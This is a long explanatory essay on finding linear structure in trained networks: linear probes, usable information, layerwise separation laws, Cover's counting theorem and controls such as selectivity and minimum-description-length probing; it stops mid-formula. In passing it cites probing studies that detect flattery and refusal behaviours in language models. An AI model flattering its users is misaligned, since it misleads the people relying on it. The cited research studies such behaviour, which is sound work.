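# Finding simple structure, such as linear separability, inside trained neural networks

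## What is linear separability, and why look for it inside a nonlinear network?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each animal that might be in it. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting function is usually too complicated for a person to follow, but researchers keep finding simple structure inside these networks. Partway through a vision model, the points representing pictures of animals may all lie on one side of a flat surface and those representing pictures of objects on the other. In a language model, the arrow from the point for "king" to the point for "queen" may be roughly the same as the arrow from "man" to "woman". The broadest claim of this kind,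 the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Linear separability is the oldest and simplest of these structures, and most of the others build on it.

### Layers and activations

A network consists of layers of units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias, which gives w·x + b (w·x is shorthand for w1·x1 + w2·x2 and so on). It then passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Perhaps the most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). It keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

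Without that second step, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With ReLU between the layers, the network can compute functions made of many flat pieces joined at creases, and with enough pieces it can approximate almost any function.

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a small network that classifies handwritten digits with 97.0% accuracy on new images. It takes in 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and passes them through a hidden layer (one between input and output) of 512 units to ten output units, one per digit. For each image, the hidden layer produces a list of 512 numbers, called the layer's activation, which can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Ten thousand images give a cloud of ten thousand points. "Structure inside the network" means the shape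 of such clouds, for example where the sevens lie relative to the ones.

### Separating points with a flat surface

Two groups of points are linearly separable if a flat surface can divide them, with one group entirely on each side. The surface is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions, such as 512. In any number of dimensions, the groups are separable if there is a list of weights w and a number b such that the score w·x + b is positive for every point x in one group and negative for every point in the other. The surface is the set of points whose score is zero. The vector w is perpendicular to it, so any separating surface has an associated direction, and a point's score increases as the point moves in that direction.

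This is the same weighted sum that a unit computes, so two groups are linearly separable exactly when a single unit with a threshold could tell them apart. Machines built on that principle, called perceptrons, date from the late 1950s, and their limits soon became clear. When inputs and outputs are all yes or no, 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs are linearly separable, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs are.

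Exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, is one of the two functions of two binary inputs that are not linearly separable (the other is its negation). The four possible inputs form the corners of a square, with the two that should give 1 on one diagonal and the two that should give 0 on the other. No line separates the two pairs. Suppose some w1, w2 and b separated them. The corners (0,0) and (1,1) must score below zero, so b < 0 and w1 + w2 + b < 0, and adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b < 0. The corners (1,0) and (0,1) must score above zero, so w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, and adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. The same quantity cannot be both negative and positive. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation famous in 1969.

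One hidden layer removes the difficulty. Jurafsky and Martin work through a solution with two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1):

| Input (x1, x2) | Correct answer | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the space of h1 and h2, a single threshold, such as one half, now gives the right answer every time. Both units start from the sum x1 + x2, which places the four corners along a line at positions 0, 1, 1 and 2. No single threshold on that sum works, because the points that should give 1 sit between those that should give 0. But h2 stays at zero until the sum passes 1 and then rises, which bends the line. The three positions become the corners of a triangle, and a straight line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two.

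Someone chose those weights by hand, and training rarely produces weights this simple. *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives an example with three yes-or-no inputs p, q and r, where the answer is q if p is 1 and r if p is 0. This function is not linearly separable either. A person would solve it with the hidden units ReLU(p + q − 1) and ReLU(r − p). One training run instead arrived at ReLU(2.47p + 0.0000236q − 2.74r + 2.74) and ReLU(3.62p + 4.01q + 0.228r − 3.84), and other runs can give quite different weights. The chapter concludes that it is hard to explain why even this network works, and that realistic networks have too many weights to try.

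The activations of that same network are much easier to understand. If we pass all eight inputs through the trained hidden units and then through the output unit's weights, the four inputs whose answer is 1 score about 4.95 or higher, while the other four score about −5.9 or lower. A straight line easily separates the two groups. The weights differ from run to run and are hard to interpret, but any run that solves the task must end with hidden points that a line can separate, because the output unit only takes a weighted sum of the hidden activations and applies a threshold.

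The same holds for large classifiers, whose last step is also linear, and it can force a network to distort its input severely. Suppose two classes form interlocked rings in three-dimensional space. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that any continuous map of that space into itself that makes the rings linearly separable must also unlink them. If a plane separates two rings, each can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other, which linked rings cannot do. Stretching and twisting the space can't unlink the rings, so the network has to fold or flatten something, or move the points to a layer with more dimensions, where one ring can be lifted clear of the other.

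So we should expect the training labels to be linearly separable at the last layer of an accurate classifier, because the design requires it. Linear separability is more interesting when it appears in earlier layers, where the training objective does not require it, or when it involves a concept the network was not trained to output.

### Information present and information easy to read

Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so it cannot add information about the picture. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, makes this precise. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X or Y reduces uncertainty about the other. If Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). When X is the correct label, Y the image and Z any layer's activation, this means that no layer contains more information about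 the label than the raw pixels do. This raises the question of what the layers contribute.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took this question as the starting point for the linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to the activations of a finished network. Probes are now the dominant method in the subject. Their example is a photograph of the savannah that may or may not contain a lion. Whether it does is at most one bit of information, which the file already contains. They show the file as a hex dump (the raw bytes printed as digits and letters) and as a picture, with a caption that concludes, "Computational convenience matters. Not just entropy." The hex dump has, if anything, more information, but a person would need the picture to spot the lion in time to get away.

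The exclusive-or network shows how a layer can lose information about the input and still make the answer easier to compute. If the four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits. The hidden layer sends (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point, so it carries only 1.5 bits. It adds no information about the answer, but it allows a single threshold unit to compute it, which is impossible from the original input.

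Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a quantity. Fix a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average surprise (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer) that any member of V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and let H_V(Y|∅) be the same thing without access to X. The usable information is the difference:

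I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. In the paper's example, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, given unlimited computing power, but a realistic reader has close to zero usable information from the encrypted version until somebody decrypts it. Exclusive-or behaves the same way when V is the family of linear classifiers. The best linear classifier on the raw corners can only assign each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information there is 0 bits, compared with the full 1 bit on the hidden layer.

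In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard language model almost surely gives different activations to different prompts, both at the start of training and after any finite number of training steps. They found no two prompts with the same activations in billions of comparisons across six models, and they wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's activations at every position. The proof assumes smooth nonlinear functions, so it does not cover ReLU, which can merge inputs as it does in the exclusive-or network. It also assumes exact real numbers, so heavy rounding could in principle give different prompts the same activations. Where the proof applies, every layer contains whatever information the prompt contains about, for example, the verb's tense or the author's mood. Asking whether a particular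 layer contains that information is therefore uninformative, but layers can differ in how much work it takes to extract it.

Researchers must choose how much work a decoder may do, and the choice affects what it can extract. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) counts information as usable if later layers could easily extract it, even with nonlinear steps. That standard is reasonable but generous, since a powerful enough decoder can extract almost anything from almost any layer. Requiring a linear decoder is stricter. Besides being convenient, a linear decoder resembles the first step of a unit's computation, which is to take a weighted sum of its inputs. A single unit in the next layer could therefore detect a linearly separable concept in one step, though measuring separability alone can't show whether any unit does.

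The puzzle also applies to whole networks. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so classical theory implies that the large trained network contains almost no information. They find that conclusion absurd, and they also resolve the puzzle by limiting the observer's computing power.

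### Other kinds of simple structure

A separating surface shows little more than which side a point is on. A concept direction is a stronger finding, because it implies that moving along one fixed vector changes the concept in the same way from many starting points. Word vectors made this idea popular. For example, adding the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" to the vector for "king" gives a vector near "queen". Such analogies do not always work. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on one test of them and under 30% on a larger one. They conclude that a claim about linear structure is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. This seems right, and much of the literature neglects it.

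Some concepts need several directions, which span a low-dimensional subspace. In some language models, for example, the days of the week form a circle within a plane. Points can also form clusters, which can reveal structure that linear separability doesn't. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compared clustering with linear separability in an image classifier, using 300 narrow classes and the broad division between animals and objects. Once a linear classifier reached its best accuracy on the broad division, its accuracy stayed the same in every later layer. Clustering identified the layer where the broad division was clearest, before the groups split into finer ones.

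Finding simple structure in a network can expose a bias, such as a direction that tracks gender or skin colour in a model that should ignore both. In a game-playing system, the structure may hold ideas that human players can learn. Recordings from animal brains show similar shapes, which has raised hopes of finding general principles that hold for any network that learns, biological or artificial.

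## How is separability measured, and how does it change from layer to layer?

Activations from real data rarely split without error, so researchers measure how close the classes come to being linearly separable. They usually use linear probes, which Alain and Bengio compare to thermometers. Probes attached to many layers measure how well each layer separates the classes, without affecting the network.

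### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose we want to know how well the ninth layer of an image classifier separates cats, dogs and horses. We freeze the network's weights, run a few thousand labelled photographs through it, and store each photograph's label and ninth-layer activation, h. Storing the activations saves time because fitting a linear classifier to them takes many passes through the data. With one large network, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second by running the network and about 6,000 a second by reading stored activations from disk.

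The probe computes the class scores as Wh + b, where W has one row of weights per class and b has one constant per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers, so the whole probe is softmax(Wh + b). With only two classes, it reduces to logistic regression, which uses a single weight vector w and a single constant b, and gives one class the probability 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

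We fit W and b by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. We then count the probe's errors on photographs not used in the fit, because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples, even if their labels are random.

The fit is well defined because the loss is convex. If an example's scores are z1, z2 and z3 and the correct class is the first, its loss is log(e^z1 + e^z2 + e^z3) − z1. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The scores depend linearly on W and b, so the loss is convex in W and b too, and averaging over examples keeps it convex. If no small step from a point lowers a convex function, that point is a global minimum. Fits that start from different random weights will therefore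 reach the same lowest loss, and a poor result is due to the activations, not to a fit that got stuck. A probe with hidden layers would lose this guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use one.

If a probe perfectly separates the training points, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero but never reaches a minimum. Researchers usually prevent this by adding a small penalty on the size of the weights.

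### The difference of means

A simpler method, which needs no fitting, is to subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other. Suppose a layer has two units, and three positive film reviews produce the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), while three negative ones produce (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 1), so the direction is (4, 1), and a review with activation (x1, x2) scores 4·x1 + x2. The point halfway between the averages scores 13.5, which is a natural threshold. The positive reviews score 17, 23 and 26 and the negative ones 4, 10 and 1, so all six fall on the correct side.

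This method ignores the shape of the groups. Suppose the positive reviews are instead at (0, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5), and the negative ones at (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5). The averages are (2, 3) and (4, 3), so the threshold halfway between them is x1 = 3, which puts (4, 5) and (2, 1) on the wrong sides. Yet x2 − x1 equals 1 for every positive review and −1 for every negative one, so the groups are linearly separable and a probe would find a line between them.

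The same problem affects measures built on group averages. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) tracks concepts through language models by dividing the distance between two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. It warns that two layers with the same value can differ in how well the best classifier would do, especially because a few dimensions account for most of the spread in these models. In the stretched example, the averages are 2 apart and the points are typically about 2.3 from their own average, so the groups appear mixed by this measure even though a line separates them perfectly.

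### Alain and Bengio's measurements

Alain and Bengio's best-known result comes from ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into a thousand categories. It has 16 blocks of layers, each of which adds a correction to the activation it receives. A probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time, and a probe on the last block was wrong 31% of the time. The error on held-out images fell at almost every block in between:

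| Blocks | Channels | Error at the first of these blocks | Error at the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The error rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77 between blocks 7 and 8. The comparison between blocks isn't entirely fair, because Alain and Bengio shrank each activation by averaging every channel (the responses of one filter) over the whole image. Later blocks have more channels, so their probes had more inputs, and the same averaging would reduce a raw photograph to its average red, green and blue. That could explain some of the improvement, but the error also falls steadily within each row of the table, where the number of channels stays the same.

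Alain and Bengio dealt with size differently in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, whose early layers produce up to a few million numbers per image. They gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen numbers from its layer. This favoured small layers, since 1,000 is a quarter of a layer with 4,000 numbers but under 0.3% of one with 426,320. They acknowledged that they had no simple, fair solution. Most of the probed layers had more than 100,000 numbers, though, and after two weeks of training the error again fell at almost every step from the input to the output.

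In a smaller experiment, on a network for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training. Because random weights alone can produce such a drop, later researchers use untrained networks as a baseline. The largest improvement came at the first ReLU. This agrees with a theorem about a different measure, which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. Their measure is the smallest number of class B points that can lie on the same side of a flat surface as all of class A. The weighted sums in a layer cannot change that number unless they discard a dimension, so any improvement has to come from the nonlinear step.

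Probes can also help developers find layers that a network isn't using. Alain and Bengio deliberately built a bad network for MNIST, with 128 layers of 128 units, which is too deep to train in the ordinary way. They then added a skip connection, a path that carried the input directly past the first half of the layers. The network could now be trained, and the loss fell with no sign of a problem. But the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first 64 layers, even though their weights were not zero. The network had learned to classify digits with its second half alone, and a developer who watched only the loss would have kept twice as many layers as the network used.

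### The law of data separation

Other measures also improve with depth. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) compared the spread within classes with the distance between them and found that separability improved steadily from layer to layer on simple image datasets. The same happened over tens of layers in deep belief networks, which learn without class labels.

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a much more exact pattern. Let SSw be the matrix that describes how points vary around the average of their own class, and SSb the matrix that describes how the class averages vary around the overall average. Their measure, separation fuzziness, is

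D = Tr(SSw SSb⁺)

where SSb⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of SSb (a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none) and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. With two classes of equal size, D is the variance within the classes along the line joining their averages, divided by the square of half the distance between those averages. Tight, distant clusters have a low D.

Under the law, each layer multiplies D by roughly the same factor ρ, so that after l layers D_l ≈ ρ^l·D_0. If so, a graph of log D against layer number is a straight line. He and Su trained nine networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using 4, 8 or 20 layers and three training algorithms. The correlations between log D and layer number ranged from −0.997 to −1.000. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and, by the law, should end at about 2% of its original value.

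This pattern emerges during training, and in an untrained network fuzziness may rise with depth. The lower layers improve faster early in training, and the higher ones catch up later. In a 20-layer network, the straight line began to emerge after about 100 passes through the data. It also depended on batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples. In residual networks like ResNet-50, the law held from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it did not seem to hold for the language model BERT. He and Su calculated D on the training images, so the law describes how a network arranges examples it has already fitted.

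He and Su also give a reason to want every layer to reduce D by the same ratio. The overall reduction in D is the product of the layers' ratios. Suppose two layers together cut D to a quarter, and some disturbance adds a small ε to each ratio. If both ratios are 1/2, the product changes by about ε. If one is 1/4 and the other is 1, it changes by about 1.25ε. An equal split is always the least sensitive to the disturbance, provided the disturbance is the same in every layer, which they admit is improbable in practice.

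Fuzziness and linear separability are different properties. A line perfectly separates both sets of film reviews above, but one has D = 0.19 and the other has D = 2.67. Even a purely linear step can reduce D. For the stretched groups, keeping x2 − x1 and dividing x1 + x2 by ten lowers D from 2.67 to about 0.001 but leaves the groups exactly as separable as before. He and Su's statement that linear transformations leave fuzziness roughly unchanged therefore cannot be true of all linear transformations. Because linear steps can reduce D, *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) could prove a similar law, with a constant rate of compression within classes, for networks that have no nonlinear functions.

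The main challenge to the law comes from Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024, revised July 2025), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*. They report that as many networks break the law as follow it, and they call it brittle. In experiments on MNIST, they varied how nonlinear the units were, from a plain weighted sum to a full ReLU, and how much randomness the training involved, for example from wrong labels or from dropout (switching off random units). With strong nonlinearity and little randomness, the deep layers did most of the separating. With weak nonlinearity and a lot of randomness, the shallow layers did. The layers contributed equally only when nonlinearity and randomness were in balance, and those networks also had the highest accuracy on new images. When Shi and colleagues added noise to the training of an image classifier that relied too much on its deep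 layers, the layers' contributions became more even and accuracy improved. Equal progress across layers therefore looks more like a sign of well-chosen training settings than a general law.

Probe accuracy can also level off well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), probes on classifiers of small colour photographs came close to the network's final accuracy after about five layers of a 12-layer network and about eight of a 19-layer one. Accuracy barely changed after that, although the remaining layers kept compressing the activations. This is compatible with He and Su's result, because clusters can keep tightening after a flat surface has separated them.

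### The middle layers of language models

The probes for all these image classifiers predicted the same classes that the networks had learned to output. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), but researchers usually probe it for something else, such as the sentiment of a review. Many such concepts are easiest to read from the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite studies that found this for sentiment and political perspective. They also cite a study of six behaviours, including flattery and refusal, that got its best results at layer 15 of 28. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) probed six models for factual correctness. Probe accuracy rose from chance to a peak between 21% and 52% of the way through the layers, then fell by 7 to 12 percentage points by the final layer.

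The best layer depends on the concept, even within one model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe that predicted whether a small model would answer correctly did best in the middle layers, while a probe that distinguished refusals from wrong answers kept improving up to the last block. For some concepts, performance can also level off partway through the network. *How Much is Left?* (2026) estimated how many tokens a model had yet to write, and the error fell through the middle third of the network, then stayed at around 80 tokens.

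A concept can also make up a smaller share of the activations in later layers and still be readable. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, gave seven models scenarios with time horizons from one day to 500 years. At every depth, the average activation for each horizon moved along the probe's direction roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon. But relative to the overall size of the activations, this movement was largest in the early to middle layers and shrank towards the output.

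The next token, by contrast, becomes steadily easier to predict with depth. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, fitted a linear regression from each layer's activations to the next token's index number in the vocabulary. In models of several designs, each layer multiplied the share of unexplained variance by a nearly constant factor. The effect can be small. For GPT-1 the factor was about 0.993, which removes only about 7% of the unexplained variance over its twelve layers. Index numbers are also close to arbitrary labels, so this is a crude way to measure prediction. The trend is still informative, because the current token became harder to recover with depth as the next one became easier.

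The outputs a network was trained to produce thus seem to get easier to read up to the last layer, while other concepts are often easiest to read earlier. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in one experiment, reported in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. When they probed a general-purpose vision model on images unlike those it had been trained on, probes were most accurate on the middle layers. After they trained the model further on the new images, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers, as it had for Alain and Bengio. Lee and colleagues still regard the reason for the middle-layer peak as an open problem.

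The advantage of the middle layers can also be small. Odonnat and colleagues tested nine language models on 24 classification tasks and found that the best position was 50–70% of the way through the model. But moving the probe from the final layer's output to the output of a layer at 60% depth changed average accuracy by only −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points. The gain was 2.0 to 3.5 points when they also read the activations at a different position within the layer, just after a step that rescales them. They chose these positions after seeing which scored best on the test data. Selecting the highest score in this way tends to overstate the advantage, because some of it is luck.

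## How do we know the probe is not doing the work?

A probe may separate two classes perfectly because the network has arranged the activations by class. It may also succeed because the space has so many dimensions that a flat surface could separate almost any two groups of points. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover calculated how many ways a flat surface can divide a set of points into two groups.

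### Counting separable labellings

Give each of P points a label, yes or no. There are 2^P ways to do this. Cover's theorem gives the number of these labellings that a flat surface through the origin can separate in N dimensions:

C(P, N) = 2·Σ (P−1 choose k), for k from 0 to N−1

Here (P−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of P−1. The points must be in general position, meaning every set of N or fewer of them is linearly independent. A probe with a bias term can use surfaces that miss the origin. The bias is equivalent to an extra dimension in which every point has the value 1, so for this probe N is the number of units plus one.

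*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If some surface that separates the old points according to their labels also passes through the new point, a tiny shift of the surface can put the new point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise it extends to only one. Forcing the surface through a particular point removes one degree of freedom, so of the C(P, N) separable labellings of P points, C(P, N−1) extend in two ways. Therefore C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1). Applying this rule repeatedly, starting from the two labellings of a single point, gives the formula.

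For four points in a plane and a probe with a bias term, N is 3, so the formula gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. The same number of yes-or-no functions of two inputs are linearly separable.

With 2,000 examples from a layer with 4,096 units, the sum includes every possible term, so it equals 2^1999. Doubling it gives 2^2000, the total number of possible labellings. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that this happens whenever the points are in general position and do not outnumber the dimensions. A probe could separate 2,000 film reviews perfectly by sentiment, but it could do the same if coin flips decided the labels, so perfect accuracy on the training examples does not show that the layer represents sentiment.

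A perfect fit is less likely to occur by chance when there are more examples. Exactly half of all labellings are separable when P = 2N, which here means 8,194 examples. The share drops quickly beyond that and is effectively zero at 10,000. A perfect fit to 10,000 examples would be good evidence that the labels and the activations are related.

A flat surface can also separate real data in fewer ways than the formula suggests. The 16 possible inputs to a function of four yes-or-no variables would have 3,882 separable labellings if they were in general position, but many of them lie on common planes, and the true number is 1,882. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theorem to such data. If all the activations lay exactly in a 100-dimensional subspace of the layer, the halfway point would come at about 200 examples instead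 of 8,194. This lower figure is less reliable if the activations only lie close to the subspace, because a probe with large weights can amplify their small spread outside it.

### Held-out data and control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out examples can show whether it has only memorised its training labels. A probe that has memorised 2,000 labels set by coin flips will get about half of the next 2,000 right. When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, some surfaces that separate them perfectly will label a new example "yes" and others will label it "no", so a perfect fit on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct labels on new ones. High held-out accuracy therefore requires some real relation between labels and activations.

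But a probe can also memorise things that recur in the held-out data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) demonstrated this with ELMo, a 2018 language model. The probes read the activation for one word at a time and predicted its part of speech, out of 45 tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "run" drew the tag for an adjective, it kept that tag in every sentence. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Since most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, the memorised tags still work there.

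Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their held-out results for ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

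The large hidden layer improves accuracy by 0.1 points and makes the probe far better at memorising. It has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 in the linear probe. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linear probes can memorise too. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

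Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it to predict the part-of-speech tag. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy doesn't mean that it represents parts of speech better.

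The same example shows a weakness in the measure: accuracy on the control task depends on how clearly a layer identifies words, as well as on how much the probe can memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that probes a model by prompting it. Accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below the accuracy on real tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations may contain information about the labels even when those labels are random.

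High selectivity can also mislead. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, which I think is too strong a conclusion for any probe. Suppose a layer represented only spelling. A probe could learn that words ending in "-ed" are usually past-tense verbs, which would help it predict real tags but not random ones. Selectivity would be high even though the layer did not represent parts of speech as such.

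A control task therefore has to match the shortcut one suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning led to the right answer more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all the activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can exploit position. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks every other link. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability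 that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5.

### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, but the random tags were much harder to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference in difficulty in bits.

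Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending the label takes −log2(p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the total number of bits must somehow account for the probe too.

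In the method that is easier to implement, the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price, which is log2(K) bits each if there are K classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode a larger block, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t·log2(K) − Σ log2 p_i(block i+1)

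where t is the number of labels in the first block and p_i is the probability from a probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe learns it from a few examples and the remaining labels are cheap. The other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly, and charges more for a weight that needs a precise value.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

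| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because layer 0 ignores context, and a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas its random tag never changes. The code for the random tags was still about 1.7 times as long as the code for the real ones. The variational code also removed units that the probe did not need. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

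Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Layer 1 had higher accuracy with one random seed and layer 2 with another, but layer 1 consistently had the shorter code. Using code length improves on tuning a probe by hand until its selectivity looks good. However, a short code shows only that the labels are regularly related to the activations. It would be just as short if that relation depended on spelling, topic or anything else that predicts the label.

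### Comparison with an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a very large number of tests without correcting for that number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduced the problem in BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the analysis found many apparently significant correlations between activations and sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

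Correcting for multiple tests removes that result. It is harder to deal with cases where probes of a random network really are accurate. This can happen because random weights do not erase the input. "Awful" and "superb" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which of them goes with a bad review. To support any claim about what a network has learned, we therefore need to compare it with an untrained network of the same design.

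Voita and Titov compared a trained ELMo with a version that kept its word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above them. For parts of speech, accuracy on the first layer was 97.8% in the trained network and 95.7% in the random one, against 91.3% from the embeddings alone. So about two thirds of the apparent benefit of context required no training of the layers that supply it. Code length separated the networks more clearly, at 192 kilobits for the trained one and 294 for the random one. But the variational and online codes can give opposite results. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the second layer's variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while its online code was shorter (55 against 65).

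Probes can reach similar accuracy on representations with different structure. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and only 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe on the untrained network probably relied much more on recognising individual words.

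Besides full randomisation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes resetting only some blocks of layers, using partly trained versions of the network, or rotating the activations at random. Random rotation is useless as a baseline for a linear probe on the rotated layer, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score. It is better suited to testing claims about individual units.

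### Should a probe be simple at all?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information I(T;R) between a linguistic label T and an activation R. Any probe gives a lower bound on it:

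I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

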